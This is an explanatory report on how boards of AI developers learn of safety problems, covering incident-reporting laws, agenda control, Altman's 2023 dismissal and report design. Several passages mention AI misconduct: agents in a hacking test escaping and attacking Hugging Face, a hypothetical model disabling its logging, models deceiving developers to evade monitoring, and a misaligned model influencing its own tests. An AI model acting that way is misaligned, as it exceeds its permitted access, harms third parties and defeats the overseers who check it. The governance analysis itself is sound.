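SB 53 separately requires developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Act sets no matching deadline for telling the board.

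The definition of an incident is narrow. It includes harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes loss of control over a model, or unauthorised access to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), if someone dies or is injured. Finally, it includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not occur in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

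Under this wording, OpenAI may not have had to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The press accounts describe no deaths or injuries. The agents were taking a hacking test, but OpenAI had not designed it to make them escape and attack another company, so lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the deception category covered what they did. A board that expected to hear only about incidents the company had to report might therefore not have heard about the attack.

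Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The Act does not require anyone to send directors a copy, but directors could easily ask for one.

California's attorney general can seek a fine of up to $1 million for each violation of the rules on publishing and following frameworks and on reporting incidents. For a company with billions of dollars in revenue, the fine may matter less than the public record of a breach. The state's labour law sets out the process for staff disclosures, and the penalty for failing to pass a disclosure to directors is less clear.

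### The European code gives the board a job

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms, for example to public health and safety. The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, xAI signed only this chapter, and Meta declined.

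The code asks signatories to allocate four kinds of responsibility:

- Oversight of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk can go to a risk or audit committee of the board, or to another suitable independent body.
- Ownership of the risks, including the response to serious incidents, goes to executives who run the relevant business, such as heads of research or products.
- Support and monitoring goes to an executive, such as a chief risk officer, who doesn't also run the business activities that create the risks.
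- Assurance, which means checking whether the company's processes are adequate, can go to a head of internal audit, with help from outsiders where appropriate.

The code refers to the "management body in its supervisory function" because some European companies have one board to run the business and another to supervise it. At an American developer, directors from outside management, or a committee of them, would normally fill the supervisory role. Assurance must reach the supervisory body or another suitable independent one.

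The code improves on a bare duty to set up a system by requiring signatories to give the people responsible for managing systemic risk enough money, staff, computing power and access to information. An SSC member who lacked the help to investigate a technical briefing could cite this provision. But the code lets companies adapt the arrangements to their own structure and doesn't specify how often the board must receive assurance. A yearly presentation might be enough for some companies but inadequate for one that releases a model every month.

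Signatories report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. The deadline for the initial report ranges from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other harms, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. A company could easily meet these deadlines before its next board meeting, so directors who want to be told before the AI Office, or at the same time, need their own rule requiring it.

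Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties on providers of general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The code has no separate fines. A company that doesn't sign it must find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

### New York's deadline and the White House accord

New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. It largely follows California's approach but requires developers to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act appears to have no equivalent of California's quarterly disclosure to directors.

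The three-day deadline could still change what directors hear, because managers and lawyers would find it difficult to establish the facts and decide whether to report in that time without involving senior people. A board could require the company to send its chair a copy of every report on the day it goes to a regulator, along with a note of any incident that lawyers considered but decided not to report.

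The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, but it involves boards more directly than most of the laws do, because it provides for an external auditor and a board committee. If a company used them well, the auditor could tell directors what managers had missed or played down. How useful this would be depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor can inspect and whether the committee receives the full findings.

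The accord could also help protect directors from lawsuits. Strine observes that oversight claims usually fail when a board has a relevant committee, regular reports or outside auditors. A company that set up both parts of the accord would have strong evidence of a good-faith effort, even if the committee rarely challenged anyone. But directors would find it hard to deny having seen an auditor's written warning.

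The table gives the position in November 2026.

| Rule | Who must be told | Deadline | Sanction | In force? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Delaware's duty of oversight | The board, through a system it designs | None fixed | A suit on the company's behalf, with possible personal liability for directors | Yes |
| SB 53: anonymous staff disclosures | Officers and directors, except anyone accused | At least once a quarter | Unclear for failing to share them | Yes |
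| SB 53: critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services; an appropriate authority if danger is imminent | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes |
| SB 53: risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Up to $1 million per violation | Yes |
| EU code: assurance | The board in its supervisory role, or another independent body | None fixed | None under the code; fines under the AI Act | Yes, for signatories |
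| EU code: serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | Two to 15 days for the first report | None under the code; fines under the AI Act | Yes, for signatories |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state | 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | From 1 January 2027 |
| White House accord | Nobody by law; it provides for a board committee and an external auditor | None in law | None | Voluntary |

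## Who decides what goes on the agenda?

At most companies the chair settles the agenda of a board meeting, but managers propose most of the items and write nearly all the papers. Anthropic's chair, Daniela Amodei, is also the company's president, according to Financial Express. Delaware law sets no timetable for safety reports, so directors' chance to challenge one depends heavily on who decides what they discuss, when, and for how long.

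### How an agenda is made

The company secretary usually starts from a yearly calendar of standing items, such as the minutes of the last meeting and the quarterly accounts, which come back at every meeting or at fixed times. The secretary then asks executives what else they need to raise. The chief executive chooses among their proposals, and the general counsel adds anything that the law requires the board to approve. Finally, the chair sets the order and the time for each item. At many American companies the general counsel or a deputy is also the secretary, so the lawyer who advises managers on what to put in writing may also draft the agenda and the minutes.

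Schwartz-Ziv (2012), in *Does the Gender of Directors Matter?*, found that eleven companies in which the Israeli government held large stakes scheduled nearly all their meetings months ahead and set each agenda one to three weeks beforehand. At an AI developer with a similar timetable, a test result from the last few days before a meeting would arrive after the agenda was already full, and somebody would have to argue for dropping another item.

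Each agenda item is either for decision or for information. Directors vote on an item for decision, and the minutes record the result. They can ask questions about an item for information too, but the company doesn't have to wait for the answers before acting.

Many boards also approve routine items in a batch, with one vote and no discussion. Directors can usually take an item out of the batch to discuss it, but they have to notice it first. Suppose the batch includes a 60-page update of the company's incident plan, and one sentence on page 41 raises the severity grade at which staff must call the board's chair. A director who skipped that page would not know that, under the new plan, staff would have to call the chair about fewer incidents.

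Directors do not have to discuss either Anthropic's quarterly update on noncompliance reports or the staff disclosures required by California's SB 53. Managers could comply fully by listing both as items for information at the back of the board papers.

Some outside directors hold positions that could balance managers' influence over the agenda. The Standard reports that Reed Hastings is Anthropic's lead independent director. Lead independent directors at American companies often review the agenda before it goes out, but it isn't clear whether Hastings can add an item against the chair's wishes. The two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee are not executives, so they can probably set their own agenda, but they still depend on staff to tell them what has happened.

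OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General lets the chair of the company's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) attend every board and committee meeting of the public benefit corporation (PBC). It doesn't mention a right to put anything on the agenda of those meetings.

### Four ways to weaken challenge without hiding anything

Former OpenAI directors have complained that managers did not tell them about important matters in 2022 and 2023. Managers can also tell directors everything but leave them little chance to object.

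Directors can't read about every software fault, so managers need a threshold for what is material, meaning important enough to report. A high threshold excludes near misses. For example, if a company reports only incidents that harmed a customer or cost more than $1 million, its directors won't hear about a model that switched off its logging program in six test runs. They also won't hear about similar results from other teams, although a director who saw all the results together might suspect a pattern.

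The last item on a meeting's agenda gets whatever time the earlier ones leave. By then some directors need to leave, and nobody wants to keep them for another half hour. A chair may put a difficult subject last for a decent reason, so that it doesn't crowd out approvals the company needs that day, but the subject still gets only the time that remains.

Late papers are a problem even when they are complete. A 150-page safety assessment takes five hours to read at two minutes a page. If it arrives the evening before a morning meeting, even a conscientious director will probably read only the summary and perhaps one chapter, then face managers who have worked on it for a month. The delay may have an innocent cause, such as engineers finishing the last test that afternoon. A board can protect itself by postponing any decision whose paper arrives less than, say, five days before the meeting, unless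 the chair agrees that waiting would be dangerous.

Finally, managers can bring a decision to the board after it has become hard to reverse. Six weeks before a launch, a two-week delay may only require rearranging some work. By the evening before, the company has briefed journalists, promised the model to customers and reserved the computers to run it. The directors still have the same legal power to delay the launch, but they will want to be much surer that something is wrong before they use it. To have a real choice, a board has to ask for the decision before managers announce a launch date.

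### What the minutes of eleven companies show

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2011), in *What Do Boards Really Do?*, describe a chief executive whose company had to replace a major strategic partner. He regularly told the board which candidates he was negotiating with, then chose one himself and announced the choice as an update. The directors never had a decision to make about the partner and voted only on the legal papers, two meetings later.

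The case comes from uncensored minutes, which record what each person said and which outsiders almost never see. They cover 155 board meetings and 247 committee meetings at the same eleven Israeli companies, for one year each between 2007 and 2009. The government owned nine of the companies outright and about half of each of the other two.

Schwartz-Ziv classified 2,459 items from these minutes by hand. For each one she recorded the topic, whether the directors received an update or made a decision, and whether they asked for more information. She also noted whether they took an initiative, which could be as small as revising a detail of a lease or as large as writing a new policy. For decisions, she recorded whether the directors were given more than one option, whether they followed the chief executive's proposal and whether they all voted the same way. She checked her coding at least twice,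 but nobody else coded the minutes independently, partly because they were confidential.

| What the boards did | Average of the eleven companies | Share of all items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Asked for more information or an update | 8.0% | 11.0% |
| Took an initiative | 8.1% | 9.3% |
| Rejected all or part of the chief executive's proposal (decisions only) | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Did not vote unanimously (decisions only) | 3.3% | 2.5% |
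| Had two or more options to choose from (decisions only) | 1.0% | Not given |

The first column of figures counts each company equally, while the second gives more weight to companies that discussed more items. The abstract of the 2011 paper gives 3.3% as the rate at which boards disagreed with the chief executive, but its tables give 2.5% for this and 3.3% for votes that were not unanimous. The peer-reviewed version, Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach's *What do boards really do?* (2013), uses 2.5%.

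The boards that Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach studied probably made more decisions than they received updates. The paper reports votes on 1,422 decisions, and its breakdown by topic adds up to the same number. On that count, 58% of the items were decisions and 42% were updates. The exception was business issues, such as the choice of a partner, about two-thirds of which reached the board as updates. One passage in the paper gives the totals the other way round, with 1,422 updates and 1,037 decisions, and NBER's summary of the research, *What Do Boards Really Do?* (2012), also has updates outnumbering decisions.

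In 63% of the meetings, the directors asked for more information, took an initiative or voted differently from how the chief executive wanted. They asked for more information on 26% of audit items but on only 5% of continuing business, a category that included the brief updates with which most board meetings opened. They never asked for more in the 58 cases where a committee's decision came to the full board for quick ratification.

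Those items may have been less worrying, so the figures don't prove that a short slot discourages questions. Still, if an AI developer's board spends only two minutes ratifying its safety committee's view, it would be unwise to count that as a second check.

Two of the companies asked their boards to approve expensive early-retirement schemes. One board accepted a total cost without hearing the assumptions behind it, and approved the scheme almost at once. The other received detailed figures but still asked who would qualify and what kinds of staff the company would hire instead. It approved the scheme at its next meeting, after managers had answered. Its questions had more influence because it could postpone the decision.

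### How far do these findings carry over to AI developers?

Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach think other boards behave in much the same way. They point out that earlier researchers who interviewed directors of large American companies also found them reluctant to confront the chief executive. The Israeli boards were also of ordinary size, with 8.4 directors on average.

But the sample is small. Government ministers appointed the directors, who earned between $185 and $350 per meeting and had no stake in the company's success. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach expect directors with more money at stake to be more active. On the other hand, the law barred the chief executive from being a director at these companies, whereas Anthropic's chief executive sits on the board that his sister chairs. The study also can't show how well directors cope with evidence as technical and short-lived as a model evaluation.

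The 2.5% figure does not measure how little influence directors have, because minutes leave out private conversations, and a chief executive who expects an objection may change the proposal before anyone votes. One of the Israeli boards wanted deep cuts to a budget, but approved the chief executive's figures after he called its intervention close to a vote of no confidence. The vote therefore shows no disagreement.

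At an AI developer, directors' requests for information are probably a better sign of challenge than votes against management. Zico Kolter testified that questions and data requests from OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee delayed models far more often than its formal requests did, which fits the pattern Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found in Israel. An outsider would also want to know whether directors received the information they asked for. Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach could not tell, because managers often provided it outside board meetings.

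### Twelve incidents in an hour

A meeting's agenda can limit how closely directors question incident reports. In a hypothetical example, a board meets for three hours each quarter. Formal business takes 30 minutes, and three model reviews take 30 minutes each. That leaves 60 minutes for twelve incidents, or five minutes each. If the presenter speaks for three of those minutes, the directors have two minutes for questions about each incident.

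Managers have put the incidents last on the agenda. If each model review overruns by ten minutes, the time for incidents falls to 30 minutes, or two and a half minutes each, and a presenter who needs three can't finish. The discussion would then be cut short even though no one had decided to avoid the subject.

Now suppose the chair of the safety committee sets the order and puts the incidents straight after the formal business. An overrun cuts into the model reviews instead, and the board can postpone the review of a model that is still months from release. The incidents keep their hour, but each still gets only five minutes.

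If a board has an hour to discuss twelve incidents, sorting them by severity lets it spend more time on the serious ones. Suppose two are severe, three are moderate and seven are minor. The board could give each severe incident 20 minutes, which would give directors time to ask what the engineers saw, who knew and what would have happened if nobody had noticed. Each moderate incident could get five minutes, and the minor ones could go into a written list, with five minutes for questions about all seven. If the board also saved 20 minutes by approving its routine business in a batch, it could give each severe incident half an hour.

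The weakness is that whoever sorts the incidents can misjudge them. In June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff advised that a test run did not need to stop. Two weeks later, agents from that test attacked Hugging Face. An incident like that might have ended up among the seven minor ones. The list should therefore describe each incident in plain terms as well as giving its grade, and any director should be able to move an incident up.

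The committee chair could also pick one minor incident at random for a full discussion. If one of the seven minor incidents had the wrong grade, the chair would have only a one-in-seven chance of picking it. But staff would know that they might have to defend any grade through 20 minutes of questions.

### An agenda that OpenAI shares with California

Overseers outside a company usually have even less control over what they discuss with it, but paragraph 18 of the California memorandum gives the attorney general's office some. Senior members of OpenAI's PBC must be available to meet the office every quarter, and more often as needed. Members of the nonprofit's Mission and Strategy Committee must be available twice a year. Before these meetings, OpenAI must work with the office to set an agenda and to ensure that the office gets timely information about OpenAI's operations and its progress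 towards its mission.

Officials can therefore raise a subject that OpenAI would not have chosen, and OpenAI can't easily claim to be unprepared for it. But the paragraph doesn't say what happens if the two sides disagree about an item. It also doesn't mention incidents or the SSC, so officials who want to question Kolter about a release have to ask for him.

Joint preparation also helps only with matters officials have some reason to ask about. In early July 2026, for example, they could not have proposed an item on the agents' message board, which even OpenAI's incident leaders had missed. A standing question such as "Has any model reached the internet without permission since we last met?" would work better, because managers could not answer it accurately without asking several teams. Neither side appears to have published any of these agendas, so it is unclear whether officials ask such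 a question.

### Why managers should still have a say

Taking managers out of the process would be a mistake. The head of safety has seen all forty tests and can tell directors which two most need their attention. Directors who drew up the list alone would have to rely on the news and their own specialities. At one of the Israeli companies, directors showed real initiative, but on a matter that was probably not the best use of their time. One director persuaded the board to look closely at who was entitled to a company car, and the board examined the question over two meetings and wrote a new policy.

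A board can keep the managers' advice and still limit their control of the agenda. A common safeguard is a standing safety item, early in every meeting, with the same measures each time: new incidents and their grades, any grades that managers later lowered, and any planned tests that they cancelled. Otherwise, managers may drop the measures that look bad. Another Israeli chief executive stopped reporting his company's operational indicators to the board once they had deteriorated badly enough. If the board had required the same indicators at every meeting, the omission would have been obvious. A standing item can still become a routine. Boeing's directors were discussing safety at every meeting when a panel came off one of its aircraft.

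A board can also give each director the right to add a safety item to the agenda. The chair could decide how long to spend on it but not whether to include it. This would matter most where the chair is an executive, as at Anthropic. OpenAI could give the same right to the SSC's chair, who can now only observe meetings of the PBC's board. Some directors might use the right to raise a pet subject, which would take up perhaps ten minutes of the board's time.

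Private sessions with safety staff let directors hear about matters that managers left off the agenda before any director could ask about them. In the Israeli minutes, the chief executive attended almost every meeting of the board and its committees, so directors there would rarely have heard an employee speak without the chief executive present. A private session works best as a fixed part of every meeting, because then nobody has to request one and seem to accuse a colleague. Directors could spend 15 minutes asking the head of evaluations what they would have put on that day's agenda. The head of evaluations may still answer cautiously if the chief executive alone decides their pay and promotion, so the board would need a say in those too.

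## Does it matter who presents a report and how it is written?

Four OpenAI directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 after deciding that they could not trust what he told them. As chief executive, he was also their main source of information about the company, so they had little to check his word against. One remedy is to have a head of risk report directly to the board, and studies of banks give some support to this. But after the space shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003, investigators found that engineers had put their most important doubt at the bottom of a slide, a problem that a different presenter would not have solved.

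### What did Altman tell the board?

When the board of OpenAI's nonprofit dismissed Altman, it had six members. Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever were executives. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, who later joined the Safety and Security Committee (SSC); Helen Toner, a researcher in AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever sided with the three outsiders. Four days later, the board agreed to rehire Altman.

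Some of the evidence about what Altman told OpenAI's board is sworn testimony from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit's mission. The case went to trial in April 2026, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Other claims rest on documents or on unsworn interviews and journalism. Sworn witnesses can still be wrong, and OpenAI argued that Musk sued mainly to damage a competitor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

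The best-known claim is only an allegation. Toner said in a May 2024 interview that nobody had informed the board before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Fortune (2024) quotes her as saying, "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter." She must have meant the outside directors, since the executives on the board would already have known about the release.

Altman replied a few days later that he significantly disagreed with Toner's recollection. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who had joined the board after the dismissal, argued in The Economist that ChatGPT had begun as a research project. OpenAI had built it on GPT-3.5, a model that had been available for more than eight months. Their argument has some force, because a chat interface for an existing model might not have seemed worth a board paper. It explains why managers might not have told the directors, but it doesn't contradict Toner's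 claim that they hadn't.

Two allegations about GPT-4 are more serious because they concern safety checks. They come from a book by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who relied on insiders' accounts. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of an extract from the book, says that in winter 2022 Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one.

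Altman may have lied, or he may have confused features awaiting approval with approved ones. Either way, the directors would have discussed the other two enhancements in the belief that specialists had already checked them.

Microsoft also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's approval, and Altman did not tell the board. In Hagey's account, the outside directors found out only because an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting attended by people who could have told them.

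In the same 2024 interview, Toner made the broader allegation that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes. She said the directors therefore couldn't tell how well those processes were working or what needed to change. Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member* prints the transcript.

Even an accurate statement that the safety committee had approved a feature might have meant little at first. In her deposition for the trial, Toner said the committee's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to live notes by Lopatto (2026). She also compared making AI models to alchemy because there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. Directors who are told that the committee approved a feature therefore also need to know what the committee did to review it.

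### What did the executives tell the directors?

In autumn 2023 two executives complained to the outside directors about Altman. Toner said in the interview that they backed up their complaints with screenshots and other documents, and that they had since tried to play this down. Transformer took her remark as a reference to Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

Murati was less guarded under oath. In a video deposition, she said Altman had once wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, Futurism's *Under Oath* reports. Bloomberg Government adds that she accused Altman of undermining her and not always telling the truth, and Musk of "creating chaos" among executives. Her testimony about the safety board concerns a statement to another executive, not to directors, but if the chief technology officer could get a wrong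 answer about whether a model needed review, a part-time director could easily have got one too.

McCauley testified that she had worried Altman was not forthcoming enough with the board for OpenAI's unusual structure to work. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* also mentions testimony that Altman misled another director about whether McCauley wanted Toner removed.

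In a deposition on 1 October 2025, Sutskever said that the outside directors, probably D'Angelo, had asked him for supporting screenshots, and that he responded with a 52-page memo. It accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Sutskever sent it only to the three outside directors, using a form of disappearing email because he worried about leaks. He kept it from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions "disappear". Musk's lawyers used the memo as an exhibit, but that doesn't prove that its contents are true.

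Sutskever's evidence had a weakness much like the one the directors complained of. He testified that most, perhaps all, of the screenshots came from Murati. One section accused Altman of lying to her about a lawyer's view on whether GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, needed safety review. Sutskever had not asked the lawyer. At the deposition, he did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had wanted it to.

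After distrusting one person's version of events, the directors relied heavily on another person's. The memo suggested that they speak to particular employees, but Sutskever did not know whether they had, and he recalled no discussion with the other directors about doing so. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that a second-hand account should prompt further investigation.

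Toner said the directors told almost nobody in advance because they expected Altman to undermine them as soon as he suspected anything. Directors can hardly investigate a chief executive by asking around without his hearing about it, because every employee ultimately answers to him.

### What did the review find?

The new board formed a special committee, which hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023 to examine the dismissal. The firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. OpenAI published a summary of the firm's findings but not the full report.

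WilmerHale found that the old board had acted within its powers after a breakdown of trust, although Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also criticised the directors for moving quickly, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond.

Taylor, the new chair, answered Toner's interview by citing the finding that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security. That finding is about why the directors acted, and it doesn't establish whether Altman had told them the truth about safety reviews. The published summary doesn't discuss the three enhancements or the test in India. A board can dismiss a chief executive for giving it false assurances about safety without believing any product is dangerous.

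| Claim | Where it comes from | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside directors had no notice of ChatGPT's release | Toner's interview, in Transformer | Alleged; Altman disputes her recollection |
| Altman told the board that three GPT-4 enhancements had approval when only one did | Hagey's book, in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* | Alleged |
| Altman did not tell the board about the unapproved test in India | The same book | Alleged |
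| Altman wrongly told Murati that a model could skip safety review | Murati's deposition, in Futurism | Sworn |
| Altman was not forthcoming enough with the board | McCauley's testimony | Sworn |
| Sutskever sent the outside directors a 52-page memo | The memo and his deposition | Documented and sworn, though he had much of the content second-hand |
| The dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety | OpenAI's summary of the review | Documented in summary only |

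### What has changed at OpenAI since?

Altman rejoined the board when the review ended. OpenAI also announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, though it did not say whether reports to the hotline would reach directors. Taylor and Summers wrote in The Economist that they had found Altman forthcoming.

The SSC is probably the more important change, because its promised contact with the safety and security teams lets its members hear about a test without asking Altman. Its chair testified that nobody resisted the committee's requests, which also suggests a better relationship than the one Toner described. But outsiders can't tell whether its members choose which employees they meet.

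### How does a presenter shape an accurate result?

Presenters can influence directors without saying anything false. Suppose the hypothetical model that switched off its logging program in 6 of 200 simulated tasks replaced one that did so in 12. A head of product could tell directors that the new model had halved the problem. A head of safety could tell them that staff would give the model 10,000 tasks a day and that, if real work resembled the test, the model would switch off the program 300 times a day. Directors who heard only from the head of product would be much less likely to delay the release.

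The order of a report matters too. If a presenter spends 20 minutes on the 39 tests that went well before saying that the model switched off a logging program in the fortieth, directors may treat the failure as a small exception. Hearing about it first may lead them to spend that time asking what else the model might switch off.

A presenter also decides how much confidence to express. In that example, the repeat test found no problem in 50 runs. Reporting that "the behaviour did not recur" would sound conclusive, whereas a cautious presenter would say that the test couldn't rule out that the problem had got worse. If the true rate were 5.8%, almost double the original 3%, 50 independent runs would all be clean about one time in twenty (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05).

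A chief executive who controls the directors' contact with staff can choose which experts they meet. Suppose 20 people worked on the tests and eight have doubts about the release. The chief executive brings two who have no doubts, perhaps because they explain things well, and the directors conclude that the experts agree. If the directors had picked two of the 20 at random, they would have had a 65% chance of meeting at least one doubter.

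Chief executives still have good reasons to present. They are responsible for the decision, and they can weigh a test result against everything else the company knows, which a specialist may not be able to do. Directors who constantly bypassed the chief executive would also make the company hard to run. A reasonable compromise is for the chief executive to present the recommendation and the head of safety to present a separate assessment, with directors free to call anyone else who worked on the tests.

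### Did banks do better when the risk officer reported to the board?

Banks provide some evidence on this compromise because many have a chief risk officer, an executive who monitors risks across the whole bank. This officer reports to the chief executive at some banks and directly to the board at others.

*Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2012) studied 372 American banks, measuring performance by stock returns from July 2007 to December 2008 and by return on equity (profit as a share of stockholders' capital). Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better on both measures, which for stock returns generally meant losing less. Standard measures of good governance, such as having more independent directors, mostly showed no significant benefit, and some were associated with worse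 results.

A reporting line may exist formally but not in practice, so Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) looked at the risk officer's standing inside the bank. *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* presents an index for 74 large American bank holding companies, the parent companies of banks. Its measures included whether the risk officer was one of the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

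Companies with a higher score before the crisis had fewer bad loans and better returns during it. They also had lower tail risk, which Ellul and Yerramilli measured by the average fall in a company's stock on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year was associated with lower tail risk the next.

But banks choose their own risk officers. A cautious board might give its risk officer a direct reporting line, a high salary and plenty of staff, and also refuse to buy risky mortgages. Its caution would then explain both the reporting line and the bank's survival in the crisis. The Aebi study is particularly open to this objection because it compares different banks.

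Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with the problem by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes any lasting difference in how cautious companies are. They could not fully remove the effect of a change in attitude. If a new chief executive promotes the risk officer and starts selling off risky loans in the same year, the promotion may appear to have caused a fall in risk that came from the sales. The bias can also run the other way, because a bank that plans to take more risk might hire a stronger risk officer first.

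Neither study observed what risk officers told directors. The results are a modest argument for giving an AI developer's head of safety direct access to the board, and a slightly stronger one for also giving that person high rank, since an officer whom colleagues can ignore won't have much to report.

AI developers have published little about this. OpenAI does not appear to have said whether Dylan Scandinaro, its head of preparedness in May 2026, reported to Altman, another executive or the SSC. Anthropic's policy does not specify what happens if the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) disagree about a Risk Report, or guarantee that the RSO can meet directors alone.

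### Where the doubt went on the Columbia slide

A piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during its launch on 16 January 2003 and hit the left wing. The shuttle broke apart on its way back to Earth on 1 February, and all seven astronauts died. While it was still in orbit, a team of engineers from NASA and its contractors had tried to work out how bad the damage was.

The engineers had large doubts because they did not know exactly where the foam had hit and because they relied on a computer program, Crater, that used data from much smaller pieces of debris. They wanted photographs of the wing from orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

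The team presented its analysis on 24 January. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) reprinted one of the slides in its report, with an analysis by Edward Tufte, an expert on the visual display of information. According to the slide's title, a review of test data indicated "conservatism" for tile penetration, meaning that the actual damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles should be less than Crater predicted. The first main point supported this with the fact that Crater had overestimated damage in tests. Further down, in smaller type, was the point that foam could cause significant damage once it got through a tile's coating.

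The most important fact, at the bottom, was that the flight conditions were "significantly outside" the test data. The foam that hit the wing had an estimated volume of 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times that of the 3-cubic-inch test piece. A reader who saw that first would probably have wondered whether Crater's predictions were of any use.

Tufte also noted that the slide used "significant" or "significantly" five times without quantifying it. The word described both how far Crater had overestimated the damage in tests and how far the real impact lay outside those tests. A manager could read it as a technical term in one line and as a warning in another.

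The doubts faded further when a manager summarised the briefing aloud for the team running the mission later that morning. The investigators thought a senior manager could easily read the slide without realising that it described a "life-threatening situation". They were also surprised that NASA officials kept giving them slides instead of technical reports.

The slide was probably not decisive. Foam had hit shuttles on earlier flights that landed safely, and managers had come to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem. They might have dismissed even a clearer warning. But they would have had to dismiss it knowingly, and the engineers would have had a stronger case for the photographs they wanted.

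### Are written papers better than slides?

A paper about Columbia could have opened: "We do not know whether the wing is safe. The foam was about 640 times the size of our test piece, and we cannot tell where it struck. We need photographs." The slide contained the key figures, but its format did not force anyone to connect them. Bullet points let a writer list two facts and leave the speaker to explain how they are related, which is harder to do in full sentences.

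A written paper depends less on its presenter than slides do. Directors can read it beforehand, go back to a number that puzzles them and arrive with questions. With slides, much of the explanation is only spoken, so a director who missed the meeting may not be able to reconstruct it.

Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, wrote in his 2017 letter to shareholders that the company's executives write six-page memos instead of slides and read them silently at the start of meetings. Setting aside time to read would also help a board whose members had not read the papers beforehand, though 20 minutes is a lot to take from a three-hour meeting.

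A writer can bury a doubt deep in a written paper as easily as at the bottom of a slide, and a chart often shows a trend better than a paragraph does. The format matters less than whether the first page gives the recommendation, the strongest evidence against it and the result that would change the writer's mind. A board could require all three in every safety paper.

### Why staff feedback should travel with the report

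The people who write a report decide what goes on its first page, and they may honestly misjudge what matters. Better writing can't solve this problem, but Anthropic addresses it by requiring that the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) receive internal feedback along with each Risk Report. A colleague who thinks the comparison is misleading, or that 50 runs are too few, can write that down, and directors then have two views of the same evidence.

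At NASA, such a rule could have brought the engineers' doubts to senior managers in the engineers' own words. At OpenAI, feedback from the joint safety committee might have shown directors in 2022 that the committee had approved only one enhancement.

The rule also affects presenters before the meeting, because they know that directors may have read the objections. Anthropic also shares the final, unredacted report with at least 200 employees, so many colleagues could contradict a presenter who misdescribed it.

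The policy does not specify the form of the feedback. If Anthropic passed on every comment, directors might get hundreds, many of them about wording. If managers summarised the comments as "Reviewers raised some questions about methodology, which the authors addressed", the rule would achieve almost nothing. A practical version would let the reviewers choose the five most serious objections and send them to directors in the reviewers' own words, with the authors' replies.

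The drafters may also revise the report in response to feedback. This usually improves it, but directors may then receive objections to passages that no longer exist. Each objection should therefore come with a note on what the drafters changed and whether the reviewer was satisfied.

### When an AI model writes the summary

AI models already help to produce the evidence behind safety reports. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic acknowledged that staff under time pressure had used the model to fix problems in the software that evaluated it and to analyse the results. It recognised that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own tests.

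This use is likely to grow. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or AI systems. The plan makes sense because nobody could read that many logs, but a model may then determine which events a human investigator sees, several steps before anyone writes a board paper.

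No AI developer appears to have disclosed whether it uses AI models to draft board papers, or whether its directors use them to summarise long reports. A director who receives a 150-page assessment the evening before a meeting would be tempted to have a model summarise it.

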